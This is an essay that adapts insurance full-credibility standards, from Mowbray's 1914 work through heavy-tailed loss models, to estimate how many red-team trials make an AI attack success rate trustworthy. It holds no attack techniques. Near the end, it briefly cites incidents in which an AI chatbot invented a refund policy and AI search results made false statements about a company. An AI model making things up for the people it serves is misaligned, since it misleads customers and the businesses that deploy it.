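# Full-credibility standards from insurance as a rule for how many red-team trials make a safety rate trustworthy

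## The full-credibility standard and what it would ask of red-teaming

Limited-fluctuation credibility is a method that insurance actuaries use to decide how much weight to give a body of claims data. An insurer setting next year's price for a group of customers has the group's recent claims and usually other figures, such as last year's price or data from a much larger group. When the recent claims are few, chance may account for most of the pattern in them, so the actuary relies on those other figures. The full-credibility standard is the number of recent claims at which the actuary can use them alone. The idea dates from 1914, and the best-known value for the standard is 1,082 claims.

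AI developers face a similar choice when they test a system for dangerous behaviour. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to see whether it will do something its maker doesn't want it to do, such as explain how to build a phishing website. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that red teams traditionally looked for examples of what could go wrong but now increasingly produce numbers. The usual number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a human or automated judge marks as successful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes ASR as a standard metric across the literature but warns that a score is specific to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible.

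Safety teams could use the actuaries' full-credibility standard to decide when they can quote an observed rate without adjusting it for prior information. This is only a proposal, as no AI laboratory, insurer or regulator appears to apply the standard to red-team results.

### What the observed rate is an estimate of

An ASR estimates a probability, here called the harm rate. For Chouldechova and colleagues, that probability exists only relative to a threat model, consisting of a stated population of harmful requests, conditions of attack, and criterion for success. A red-team trial here means one prompt sent once, with one response judged. A failure is a response that does the harmful thing, counted in the ASR as a success for the attacker. Failures correspond to claims in insurance.

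Some published rates instead give the share of targets that fail at least once in N attempts, written ASR@N, which can be far higher than the rate per trial. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The derivation below is for the rate per trial.

Suppose a team runs 10,000 trials and records 100 failures, an ASR of 1%. A second team repeating the exercise on the same system could easily report 0.85% or 1.15%. Mahler and Dean (2001) tabulate how much such counts vary in *Credibility*, a chapter that the Society of Actuaries has used as a study note. A count that averages 100 falls within 10% of its average about 68% of the time, and within 5% only about 38% of the time.

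When data fall short of the standard, actuaries use the weighted average Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior estimate, where the credibility factor Z is between 0 and 1. When the data meet the standard, Z equals 1 and the prior estimate gets no weight.

In *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, Atkinson (2019) passes on a colleague's caution that when actuaries call data "low in credibility," they mean it gets less than full weight in an average, not that they doubt its accuracy.

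### Deriving 1,082

The actuary first chooses a tolerance k, which is the largest acceptable relative error, and the probability P with which the error must stay within that tolerance. In the best-known version of the standard, k is 5% and P is 90%.

Let N be the number of claims, and let L be its expected value. The classical derivation takes N to follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that happen independently and at a steady average rate. The requirement is that

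(1 − k)L ≤ N ≤ (1 + k)L with probability at least P.

A Poisson count with mean L also has variance L, so its standard deviation is √L. The permitted error, kL, is therefore kL/√L = k√L standard deviations.

Next comes the normal approximation: treat the count as if it followed the bell curve. Let z be the number of standard deviations on either side of the centre that enclose a share P of that curve. Any statistical table gives z = 1.645 for P = 90%. The requirement becomes k√L ≥ z, or

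L ≥ (z/k)².

With z = 1.645 and k = 0.05, the right-hand side is 32.9², or 1,082. As a check, a count averaging 1,082 has a standard deviation of 32.9, and 1.645 standard deviations is 54, which is 5% of 1,082. About nine in ten such counts would fall between 1,028 and 1,136.

The standard varies widely with the choice of k and P. Loosening the tolerance k to 10% while keeping P at 90% cuts it to 271 claims. Keeping k at 5% and raising P to 95% lifts it to 1,537. Being within 1% with 99% probability would require more than 66,000 claims. Tightening the tolerance adds the most claims, since halving k always quadruples the standard.

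The mathematics doesn't determine the choice of 5% and 90%. In *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (1962), Longley-Cook reported that actuaries frequently accepted 1,082, but he called the choice of P and k arbitrary. He thought the standard mattered mainly as a way to treat different volumes of data consistently, and he warned that setting it too high would make premiums slow to respond when accident conditions changed. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Credibility Practice Note* (2008) points out that, for the same health policy, one actuary might consider a sample of 380 fully credible while another might require at least 1,100. The note also lists thresholds from several state insurance regulators, including North Carolina's 1,082 for one class of credit insurance and Florida's 2,000 subscribers for health plans, and finds no justification offered for any of them.

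A safety team that adopted 1,082 would be adopting someone else's judgement about how much error is tolerable in a price. The formula (z/k)² is worth borrowing, but the team would have to defend its own k and P.

Actuarial students still learn how the number is derived, and American pension law still uses it. An employer needs the IRS's approval to value its pension promises with a mortality table built from its own members' deaths instead of the government's table. Under the Treasury regulation *Plan-specific substitute mortality tables used to determine present value*, the members' record has full credibility once the number of deaths reaches 1,082 times a factor that accounts for differences in benefit size. *Revenue Procedure 2024-32* (2024), the IRS's instructions to applicants, confirms that a record with fewer than 100 deaths has no credibility. The IRS expects about fifteen applicants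 a year.

### From failures to trials

A red-team trial differs from a year of car insurance in one small respect. A driver can have two accidents in a year, but a trial either fails or does not. The count of failures in n independent trials with harm rate p therefore follows the binomial distribution, with mean np and variance np(1 − p). The same steps as before lead to

k·np ≥ z√(np(1 − p)),

and squaring both sides and solving for n gives

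n ≥ (z/k)² × (1 − p)/p.

The expected number of failures at that point is (z/k)²(1 − p), slightly below the Poisson figure. Atkinson makes this adjustment for deaths and policy cancellations. In his worked example, a 1% rate requires 107,139 insured lives. The table extends the calculation to other rates, with P at 90% throughout. Its last column uses a much looser tolerance for comparison.

| Harm rate per trial | Expected failures (k = 5%) | Trials needed (k = 5%) | Trials needed (k = 30%) |
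|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 974 | about 9,700 | about 270 |
| 1% | 1,071 | about 107,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,081 | about 1.08 million | about 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,082 | about 10.8 million | about 300,000 |

The number of failures required (second column) hardly changes, while the number of trials required (third column) grows a thousandfold. This is because the standard is a number of failures, and trials matter only because they produce failures. Each time a system becomes ten times safer, it needs roughly ten times as many trials to meet the standard.

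A 50% rate needs only 1,082 trials, even though it has the largest variance. Atkinson explains that this is because the tolerance is relative. Five per cent of a 50% rate is 2.5 percentage points, which is much easier to meet than the 0.05 percentage points allowed for a 1% rate.

A run with no failures also never meets the standard, however long it is, because the standard requires at least one failure for any choice of k and P. A million clean trials are still good evidence that the harm rate is low, and a team can use them to put an upper bound on the rate.

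Using the table is also circular, because the team needs the harm rate to work out how many trials to run, and the harm rate is what it set out to measure. The American Academy of Actuaries raises the same problem for health insurance. The open textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* describes the practical workaround, which is to compare the observed number of claims with the standard instead of the unknown expected number. A red team could likewise keep a running count of failures and compare it with the standard.

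Longley-Cook observed that an insurer normally has all the data there is for a given class of business, whereas a laboratory scientist can collect more by going to the trouble and expense. A red team can also collect more data by running more trials, so it could meet the standard more easily than an insurer. Actuaries use the standard to decide how to treat a fixed set of claims, while a red team would use it to plan how many trials to run.

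### Assumptions behind the number

The derivation is short because it assumes a good deal, and red-teaming strains most of the assumptions.

The formula needs many expected failures, because the bell curve approximates the count poorly when there are few. How many it needs depends on the tolerance. To be within 50% of the true rate, a team would need about 11 expected failures by the formula, and the approximation still works fairly well there. An exact Poisson calculation gives a 90.7% chance of landing inside the range, though the misses fall more often on the high side. With a single expected failure, the formula stops working. The tolerance for P = 90% is then 164%, so the range starts below zero. Tests of well-defended systems can easily have this few expected failures.

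Counting failures also gives each one equal weight. If the team cares about total harm, the formula must include the variance of loss size, and it works only if that variance is finite. The variance may be infinite for heavy-tailed losses, where the rare largest cases dominate the total.

The standard also assumes that trials are independent. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 chat models, at each of many settings, and found a success rate per response of around 20% at most of them. That makes 4,900 responses and about 980 failures per setting, more than the 866 failures the standard requires at a 20% harm rate. But the responses all came from the same 100 prompts, and prompts differ greatly in how often they work. The rate is therefore very reliable for those 100 prompts, but as an estimate for harmful requests in general it has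 an effective sample size (the number of independent trials that would carry as much information) somewhere between 100 and 4,900, and the more the prompts differ, the closer it is to 100. A campaign, in which an attacker chooses each attempt based on earlier ones, departs even further from independence.

The harm rate must also stay constant, both while the team measures it and when someone later relies on the result. Deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic helped many pension plans towards the required 1,082, but a mortality table built on them would have overstated future deaths. The IRS's *Plan-Specific Substitute Mortality Tables for Determining Present Value* (2024) therefore scaled up the expected deaths for 2020 to 2022 to make the comparison with actual deaths fair. Under the procedure for applicants, if a plan's membership has moved more than 20% away from its average during the study,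 the sponsor must also show that the old deaths still predict future ones. A new system prompt or another round of training can change an AI system far more than that, so failures counted before the change may be a poor guide to the system after it.

Finally, the failure count has to be accurate. If the true harm rate is 1% and the judge catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the expected ASR is almost 2%, and running more trials only makes that wrong figure steadier. The prompts can also be at fault. Chouldechova and colleagues took the ten prompts filed under political activities in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and checked them against OpenAI's usage policy. They found one that would clearly violate the policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that clearly would not.

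Full credibility also means giving prior knowledge no weight. Longley-Cook insisted that no one can compute credibility from the data alone, since it also depends on the purpose and on how good the prior knowledge is. Fire records from Oregon might have high credibility for setting rates in Oregon and less for setting them in New York. A developer with years of results on earlier versions of a model may have a prior estimate worth keeping even after 1,082 failures. A wholly new kind of system may have no sensible prior, in which case a Z below 1 gives the remaining weight to a guess.

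## Fatal accidents at work, 1914

In 1914 American insurers were learning to price workers' compensation, which pays employees hurt on the job and the families of those killed. States were still passing the laws that created it, so insurers had few past claims to use. Insurers charged by payroll and wanted a separate rate for each line of work. The rate manual soon had more than 1,200 classes. George Moore told the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Society of America (1915) that five years of Massachusetts data would be enough to support a rate for only about thirty of them.

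Albert Mowbray wrote *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?* (1914) for the inaugural meeting of the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Society of America. The pure premium is the expected cost of claims per unit of payroll. Mowbray called a pure premium "dependable" if it had a high probability of lying within a chosen limit of the true one. The modern standard calls this probability P and this limit k. He knew that other things could make an observed cost misleading, such as a change in the law or the particular firms in the data, but he set them aside because he thought the effect of chance had to be settled first.

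### Temporary injuries and deaths

A trial here is one worker employed for one year, and a failure is an injury of a given kind. Mowbray used the bell curve much as the modern derivation does, and required a 90% chance that the observed rate would be within 10% of the true rate. He took his injury rates from a hypothetical table that Albert Whitney had prepared for California. The last column below is each of his rates multiplied by the matching number of workers.

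| Injury | Yearly rate per worker | Tolerance | Workers needed | Payroll at $600 each | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 0.0552 | 10% | 4,605 | $2.8 million | 254 |
| Death | 0.0006 | 10% | 448,264 | about $270 million | 269 |
| Death | 0.0006 | 60% | 12,452 | $7.5 million | 7.5 |

Most industries could not meet the requirement in the second row, so Mowbray turned to the total cost of claims, which was what the insurer needed to know. Whitney had put that total at 0.5342 weeks' wages per worker, of which deaths accounted for 0.0883, or about a sixth. Ten percent of the total is 0.0534 weeks' wages, or 60% of the cost of deaths. The death rate could therefore be wrong by 60% without changing the total by more than 10%, which reduced the requirement to 12,452 workers.

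Mowbray didn't think 12,452 workers were quite enough. With that many, the count of all accidents could still be off by about 6%, which he judged too much to add to the error already allowed for deaths, though he expected the errors to partly offset each other. If the errors are independent and all non-fatal injuries cost the same, the total could be off by about 11%, and roughly a fifth more workers would bring that back to 10%.

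He also ran the calculation in reverse, using real data. Massachusetts textile mills had 17 deaths among 166,632 workers in a year, and deaths made up about two-thirteenths of the cost of claims. He found a 99.4% probability that chance variation in deaths would change the total cost by no more than 10%. Seventeen deaths are very few for estimating a death rate, but they were enough here because deaths were a small share of the total cost.

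### When the rare harm is the expensive one

If one kind of harm makes up a share s of the total expected cost, and the total is allowed to be off by k, then the rate of that harm can be off by k/s. The number of failures needed falls from (z/k)² to (sz/k)², a reduction that disappears as s approaches 1. With a share of one sixth, about 7.5 failures are needed instead of 271.

Suppose a red team judges single responses from a chatbot. One response in 20 is mildly harmful, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and one in 100,000 is severely harmful. If a severe failure counts as 1,000 units, severe failures make up a sixth of the expected harm. The team can then accept a 60% error in the estimated rate of severe failures and needs about 750,000 responses. If a severe failure counts as 50,000 units and the failure rates stay the same, severe failures make up 91% of the expected harm. The team can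 then accept only an 11% error and needs more than 22 million responses.

Deaths got a looser tolerance because together they made up a small part of the total cost, not because they were rare. A rare AI harm that would cost more than all the others combined can't get the same tolerance, and it is also the harm for which extra trials are hardest to supply. Compensation laws fixed what a death would cost the insurer, but a red team would have to defend its own estimate of the cost of, say, help with a biological weapon before it could claim any looser tolerance.

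### Testing until a fixed number of failures

Mowbray admitted that his calculation of sample sizes was circular, since it depended on the unknown rate. He wrote that this created "an awkward situation" in borderline cases, where the actuary would have to look for evidence elsewhere. For most practical work, he thought the observed rate could serve as a first approximation.

In *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, Wu and Kawai (2025) review ways of deciding when a simulation has run long enough. They warn that a rule based on relative error may stop too early if the average so far happens to be large compared with the variance so far.

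Inverse sampling avoids the circularity by fixing the number of failures in advance and letting the number of trials vary. Mendo and Hernando (2010), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, trace the method to J. B. S. Haldane in 1945. If the harm rate is p, reaching r failures takes r/p trials on average. When the harm is rare, the standard deviation of the number of trials is about 1/√r of that average, so the relative accuracy depends almost entirely on r, which the team chooses.

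If a team decides in advance to stop after r failures, and the last one occurs on trial N, the standard unbiased estimate of the failure rate is (r − 1)/(N − 1). With r = 17 and the last failure on trial 160,001, the team would report 16/160,000, or 0.01%.

Mendo and Hernando show that, with a slightly different estimate, seventeen failures are enough to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, in either direction, with at least 90% confidence. This holds for any rate, and no estimate based on inverse sampling can give the same guarantee with fewer failures.

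Mowbray's tolerance of 10% requires many more failures. A theorem in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) shows that 681 failures are enough to meet it with 90% confidence, again for any rate. That number is conservative, since for rare harms a direct calculation gives just under 90% confidence with only 271 failures.

Rare failures still take many trials to find. At a harm rate of 0.01%, reaching seventeen failures takes 170,000 trials on average, but the team can't plan on exactly that number, because nine runs in ten would end between about 108,000 and 243,000. At one in a million the average is 17 million, and the test would never end if the system never failed. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* also covers a broader scheme that accepts an estimate within either a relative margin or a fixed absolute one. A team that doesn't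 need to tell one in a million from zero could use the absolute margin to limit the number of trials.

The method also needs independent trials. A red-teamer who finds one prompt that works and sends it sixteen more times will reach seventeen failures quickly but learn almost nothing about the harm rate.

### The wrong curve for rare events

The statistician Arne Fisher thought actuaries relied far too much on the bell curve. In a discussion printed under the same title as Mowbray's paper, Fisher (1915) argued that the curve suits events whose probability is near one half. Counts of rare accidents are lopsided, so he could not accept Mowbray's numbers. Mowbray replied that this had been his own greatest doubt. He had hoped the middle of the curve would be close enough, but he deferred to Fisher as the better judge.

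Mowbray may have conceded too much, because 269 expected deaths are enough for the normal approximation to work well, however low the death rate. Even with 7.5 expected deaths, an exact Poisson calculation gives a 90.2% chance that the count will be within 60% of the average, almost exactly the chance he had asked for. Fisher was right about the shape of the distribution, though, since the count is more than 60% too high 7.8% of the time and more than 60% too low only 2.1% of the time.

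Mowbray still looked for a method that did not assume a bell curve. *A New Criterion of Adequacy of Exposure* uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/h² of the probability in any distribution with a finite variance lies more than h standard deviations from the mean. To guarantee 90%, h must be √10, or about 3.16, compared with 1.645 for a bell curve. This raised the multiplier in his formula from 269 to 1,000, so nearly four times as much data was needed when the shape of the distribution was unknown.

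When the Society discussed the new criterion, Fisher gave an example in which the bell curve fails. One class of work, with a payroll of about $79 million, had an expected 0.9 cases of permanent total disability. The fitted bell curve put 17% of the probability below zero, although the number of cases can't be negative. Mowbray defended his criterion as a safe rule of thumb for committees that had no time to fit a curve to every class.

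The new criterion still assumed a constant hazard, which William Leslie, in *Abstract of the Discussion of the Paper Read at the Previous Meeting*, thought was its weak point. He had watched certain large firms over several years, and their risk seemed to him to vary from year to year as well as from firm to firm.

### Mowbray's two warnings

Mowbray warned in 1914 that even a dependable pure premium shouldn't be expected to match later results unless conditions stay the same. He reasoned that if a later figure differs by more than the tolerance, something has probably changed, such as workers gradually becoming more inclined to claim what they were owed. A red team could interpret a jump in its attack success rate after a model update in the same way, provided it had kept the prompts and the judging fixed.

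When harms are rare, collecting enough data can take so long that the early data goes out of date. At 17 deaths a year, the Massachusetts textile mills would have needed about sixteen years to produce 269 deaths. Mowbray wrote in his later paper that conditions changed so fast that insurers couldn't put much trust in data only a few years old. A red team has the same problem if the developer replaces the model before the count is complete.

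His second warning was about catastrophes. Under the bell curve, a catastrophic loss has almost no probability, so passing his test did not show that a premium would cover one. He wrote that the test was "not available" for industries such as coal mining and blasting unless it was greatly modified.

Coal mining shows how badly the test could go wrong. In a paper for the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Society of America, Fisher listed the deaths in American coal mines for each year from 1900 to 1914, adjusted to a constant workforce of 630,000. They averaged 2,291 a year, more than twice the modern standard of 1,082. If the deaths had been independent and the rate steady, at least nine years in ten should have come within 5% of that average, but only six of the fifteen did. The variance was 66,485, while chance alone would have produced about 2,290.

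Explosions and fires accounted for much of the excess, because one event could kill a hundred men. Fishback's *Underground accidents in the bituminous coal industry* separates these disasters from smaller accidents. From 1906 to 1907, the death rate from small accidents rose only from 16.44 to 16.48 per ten million hours worked, while the rate from large ones rose from 2.84 to 10.12. An insurer who had measured the small-accident rate precisely in 1906 could still have been unprepared for the rise in deaths from large accidents in 1907.

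AI systems can fail in both ways. A model may occasionally give a harmful answer to one user, much as a falling rock may kill one miner. It may also have a weakness that someone discovers and publishes, and that thousands of people then exploit in the same week. Judging separate responses to a fixed set of prompts measures the first kind of failure but gives little information about the second, however many responses the team collects.

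Fisher's remedy was to count the disasters separately, by size. Over 25 years, disasters that killed between five and nine people averaged about five a year, and he fitted a skewed curve to the yearly counts. Mowbray was impressed, but he suspected that, with so few observations, a considerably different set of probabilities would have fitted nearly as well. Fisher answered that predictions for a single year might be far off, but those for twenty years or more would be close. That requires the hazard to stay constant for twenty years, and Fisher's own figures give little reason to expect this. Even without the disasters, yearly deaths from 1900 to 1914 varied about seven times as much as chance would explain.

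## Car and injury claims of unequal size

Car insurance has a milder form of the problem that explosions caused in coal mining. An accident may scratch a door or leave someone paralysed, so an insurer can know its accident rate well and still badly misjudge what the accidents will cost. Even so, American car insurers spent decades judging their claim cost figures by a standard meant for claim counts.

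A trial here is one car insured for one year, a failure is a claim, and the size of a failure is what the insurer pays. The nearest red-team equivalent is one run of a scenario in which an AI agent gets a task and some tools, and a judge scores the size of any harm it does. A team that wants to know the average harm per run, not just how often the agent does harm, will need more than 1,082 failures.

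### Perryman's correction

Perryman (1932), in *Some Notes on Credibility*, worked out how many more claims an insurer needs. He started from the pure premium, which is the claim rate multiplied by the average cost of a claim, both of which are affected by chance.

Suppose an insurer expects L claims. The count then has a standard deviation of 1/√L, as a fraction of its mean. If single claims have mean M and standard deviation S, the average of L claims has a standard deviation of (S/M)/√L, again as a fraction of its mean. The ratio S/M is the coefficient of variation, or CV. For a product of two independent quantities, the squares of these relative errors add, to a close approximation:

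(relative error of the pure premium)² = 1/L + CV²/L = (1 + CV²)/L.

The last step is the same as in the derivation of 1,082, and gives

L ≥ (z/k)² × (1 + CV²).

If every claim costs the same, CV is zero and the standard is the same as before. If the standard deviation equals the mean, CV is 1 and the standard doubles. For red-team trials, the 1 in the brackets becomes 1 − p, as in the simpler formula.

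Perryman's figures for private cars show how large the correction can be. He wanted a 99% probability of being within 5%, which takes about 2,650 claims before the correction. Property-damage claims averaged $40 with a standard deviation of $71, which multiplies that number by 4.15. Injury claims averaged about $325 with a standard deviation of about $715, for a factor of 5.84, which raises the requirement to 15,500 claims. With one injury claim a year for every twenty cars, the insurer would need 310,000 car-years of data instead of 53,000.

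He didn't recommend that insurers adopt these numbers, because they would have prevented insurers from using most territories' own data. He suspected that actuaries had made the existing standard strict partly to allow roughly for claims of different sizes. Dale Nelson (1969) later remarked that actuaries had known about the factor for over 35 years and were "almost united in their indifference to its use". He suggested that an actuary without good data could assume that S is twice M, which multiplies the standard by five. Actuaries now treat the factor as part of the classical method, and Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021) include it when they first state the theory in *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*.

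A few expensive failures are enough to make the factor large for a red team. Suppose nine out of ten failures by a coding agent cost $100 to repair and the tenth costs $5,000. The average is $590 and 1 + CV² is about 7.2, so the standard at the usual settings requires about 7,800 failures. If 1% of runs fail, the red team needs about 780,000 runs, compared with 107,000 to measure the failure rate alone.

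### What 1,084 claims were worth

Mayerson, Jones and Bowers (1968), in *On the Credibility of the Pure Premium*, drew actuaries' attention back to variation in claim size, which had been neglected. Car insurers were then using a standard of 1,084 claims, essentially the same as 1,082. The three actuaries tested it on 2,116 property-damage claims that one large company handled in 1952. The average claim was $89.82 and the standard deviation was about $161, so 1 + CV² was 4.23 and the standard rose to 4,577 claims.

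They then allowed for skewness. Most claims are small and a few are very large, so the total is more likely to be far above its mean than far below it. The Cornish-Fisher expansion is a series of corrections that adjusts the percentiles of the bell curve to fit a lopsided distribution. With only the first correction, the point that the total stays below 95% of the time moves from 1.645 standard deviations above the mean to

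1.645 + 0.284 × (skewness of the total).

Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For a total of independent claims, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, so the correction gets smaller as the number of claims grows. Here the correction raised the standard from 4,577 claims to 4,713. Working backwards, the three found that 1,084 claims gave 90% confidence of being within 10.6% of the true cost, not the 5% that actuaries had supposed. Nearly all of the difference came from the spread of claim sizes, because the figure would still have been 10.3% without the skewness term.

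The workers' compensation results show that more expensive injuries can require fewer claims for full credibility. Major permanent injuries cost an average of $13,688 each and needed 1,610 claims, while temporary disabilities cost an average of $514 and needed 4,016. The permanent injuries needed fewer because their costs varied less relative to their average, and the formula uses only this relative spread. A red team studying a harm that is always about equally severe would therefore need few extra failures, even if that severity is high.

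Mayerson and colleagues told readers not to rely on their figure of 4,713 until someone had repeated the calculation with more data. Jeffrey Lange (1969) repeated it in a discussion of *On the Credibility of the Pure Premium*, using more than 300,000 claims from private cars, and got 3,434 for property damage. That was well below 4,713 but still more than three times the standard in use.

In the derivation, Mayerson and colleagues also assumed that claim sizes have finite fourth moments, meaning that the average of the fourth power of a claim is finite. This assumption matters a great deal for AI. A loss with a fixed upper limit, such as a claim under a policy that pays at most $10,000, always satisfies it, but a loss with no upper limit may not. The variance correction alone needs only a finite second moment, but it gives no finite answer without one.

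### Overestimates and underestimates

The skewness correction for car claims was so small that an actuary might reasonably skip it. Goulet (1997), in *On Approximations in Limited Fluctuation Credibility Theory*, argued that this is usually safe. For ten distributions of claim size, he compared the standard from the bell curve with standards from methods that allow for skewness. They differed by less than 1% in nine of the ten cases. One of those nine had a CV of 10, and the bell curve gave a standard of about 109,000 claims. The single claims were extremely skewed, but the distribution of their total was almost perfectly symmetrical. Unequal claims raise the standard, and adding up the larger number of claims it requires usually removes most of the skewness.

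The tenth case was a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the claim size follows a bell curve, with a CV of 7. Actuaries had reported CVs that large for some kinds of commercial insurance. The bell-curve approximation gives a standard of about 54,120 claims. Goulet prints two different figures for the refined answer, 49,232 in a table and 53,927 in the text. Both are below 54,120, so he regarded the bell-curve approximation as the cautious choice. He also found that the total would be more than 5% too high 8.9% of the time and more than 5% too low only 1.1% of the time.

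Gary Venter had reached a much higher number for the same distribution, 80,030, by setting a different requirement. The usual standard, like Mowbray's, limits errors in both directions. Venter wanted a 95% chance that the total would not be more than 5% too high. On a bell curve the two requirements are equivalent, because the usual standard leaves 5% of the probability on each side. On a curve with a long right-hand tail, Venter's is harder to meet. It also depends on more than the CV. *Classical Partial Credibility with Application to Trend* (1986) gives 80,026 for the lognormal but 57,568 for a Weibull distribution with the same CV and a lighter tail. Goulet replied that the extra claims were needed only because Venter had changed Mowbray's requirement.

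Safety testing calls for a one-sided requirement because underestimating harm has worse consequences than overestimating it. An overestimate may lead the developer to delay a release or add a safeguard it didn't need, while an underestimate may lead it to release a system that does far more damage than anyone prepared for. Venter's requirement limits overestimates, so a red team needs to require instead a 95% chance that the observed total is no more than 5% too low.

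That version is easier to meet when the distribution is skewed to the right. Reversing the sign of the skewness correction for the 2,116 property-damage claims gives a standard of about 4,440, below both 4,577 and 4,713. For the lognormal with a CV of 7, the reversed formula breaks down because any number of claims satisfies it, even one. So a red team can't use 80,030 as a safety margin. That figure would suit an insurer that already knows its expected cost and wants to know how large its portfolio must be to make it unlikely that a year's claims will exceed the budget by more than 5%.

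Underestimates are more common than overestimates, though they are usually small. Using the same property-damage data, Kenneth McIntosh (1969) calculated that a total with 100 expected claims falls below its mean about 54% of the time, and one with nine expected claims about 62% of the time. Large underestimates are unlikely as long as the actuary knows the CV and has collected enough claims for that CV. A red team, however, would have to estimate the CV from the same failures it uses to estimate the harm, and a sample that happens to contain no very large losses makes both estimates too low.

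### When the largest losses dominate

How badly this can go wrong depends on how quickly large losses become rare. For many heavy-tailed distributions, the chance of a loss larger than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/xᵃ once x is large, where a is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare if the index is 2, but only ten times as rare if it is 1.

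The mean is finite only if the tail index a is above 1, the variance only if a is above 2, and the fourth moment, which Mayerson and colleagues assumed was finite, only if a is above 4.

The Lomax distribution, also called the shifted Pareto, makes the effect on the standard easy to calculate. The probability of a loss above x is (1 + x/b)⁻ᵃ, where b sets the scale. Its mean is b/(a − 1), and for an index above 2,

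CV² = a/(a − 2).

The scale b cancels out, so the standard depends only on the index. The table uses the usual settings of 5% and 90%, and the last column assumes that 1% of runs fail.

| Tail index a | 1 + CV² | Failures needed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | about 2,900 | about 290,000 |
| 3 | 4 | about 4,300 | about 430,000 |
| 2.5 | 6 | about 6,500 | about 650,000 |
| 2.1 | 22 | about 23,800 | about 2.4 million |
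| 2.01 | 202 | about 219,000 | about 22 million |
| 2 or less | infinite | no finite standard | no finite standard |

The required number of failures more than triples as the index falls from 2.5 to 2.1, and a red team with only a few hundred failures would find it very hard to tell those two values apart. The figures may also be too optimistic, because the third moment is infinite at an index of 3 or below, so nobody can use the Cornish-Fisher correction to check the bell-curve approximation. Nelson derived a cautious alternative from Chebyshev's inequality, which Mowbray had used for the same purpose. It requires 4,000 × (1 + CV²) failures, or 24,000 at an index of 2.5 and 88,000 at 2.1.

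At an index between 1 and 2, the true average loss is finite and the observed average approaches it as data accumulate, but very slowly. Halving the error takes four times as many failures when the variance is finite, eight times as many at an index of 1.5, and 64 times as many at 1.2. The observed average is also usually too low. In large samples, it falls below the true one with probability 1/a, where a is the index, which is two times in three at 1.5 and ten times in eleven at 1.1. At an index of 1 or below, the true average is infinite, so a sample cannot estimate it.

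A team would not detect any of this from the CV of its own results, because any finite sample has a finite CV. Under a Lomax distribution with an index of 2.1, one loss in 10,000 is more than 87 times the average, and these losses account for about three-quarters of the average squared loss, on which the standard depends. A team with 1,000 failures has a 90% chance of seeing none of these large losses. If it sees none and its sample is otherwise typical, it will calculate a standard of about 6,300 failures instead of the correct 23,800, and it will also underestimate the average harm.

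LeRoy Simon (1969) published the sizes of 368,752 American fire insurance losses from 1964. Seven were above $1 million and together made up just under 2% of the money paid. With all losses at full size, the full-credibility standard was 48,075 claims. When Simon counted only the first $1 million of each loss, it fell to 33,258. Without the seven losses, it would have been about 29,400. A random sample of 20,000 of these losses, which most actuaries would consider large, would contain none of the seven about two times in three.

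### Evidence from cyber losses and AI incidents

Cyber losses are the closest thing to AI losses that insurers have measured, and several estimates put their tail index well below 2. The survey *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports values from earlier work of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' losses from fraud, errors and other operational failures. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds typical values below 0.5 for cyber losses. If those estimates are right, the average cyber loss is infinite, and no amount of claims data could make an estimate of it credible.

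In the last of these papers, the standard deviation for 719 malicious data breaches was 7.5 times the mean. An actuary who put that CV into Perryman's formula would get a standard of about 62,000 claims. Because that number is large but finite, the actuary could not tell from it that the mean itself might not exist.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 cyber events that hit more than one organisation. The claims data did not show full economic losses, so they measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed claims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The sizes fitted a power law with a tail index of 0.74, so an event ten times as large was about 5.5 times as rare. The tail index for losses in dollars may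 differ.

A lognormal distribution and a power law whose tail eventually drops away both fit Henderson and colleagues' data slightly better than a pure power law, but not by enough to choose between them. The choice matters because both alternatives have a finite variance and therefore a finite full-credibility standard. Extrapolations from the data are correspondingly imprecise. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event a hundred times the size of the largest in their data would happen once in about 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate across 10,000 resampled versions of the data was 621 years.

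Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the tail index for harm caused by AI systems, which measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if developers and insurers make little effort to control the worst cases. They cite a series of incidents as evidence. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, because of which the company had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Several families have since brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies. These incidents suggest that the largest losses are growing, but there are far too few of them to estimate the tail index.

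Trout and colleagues also report that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they caution that the data are noisy. If both trends are real, the attack success rate against a developer's system could fall while the expected harm from that system rose.

Existing records of AI incidents don't help much with measuring the size of harms. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) compares severity ratings for different kinds of harm and finds that, among direct harms, malicious content has the strongest concentration of high ratings. These ratings rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so nobody can calculate a CV or a tail index from them.

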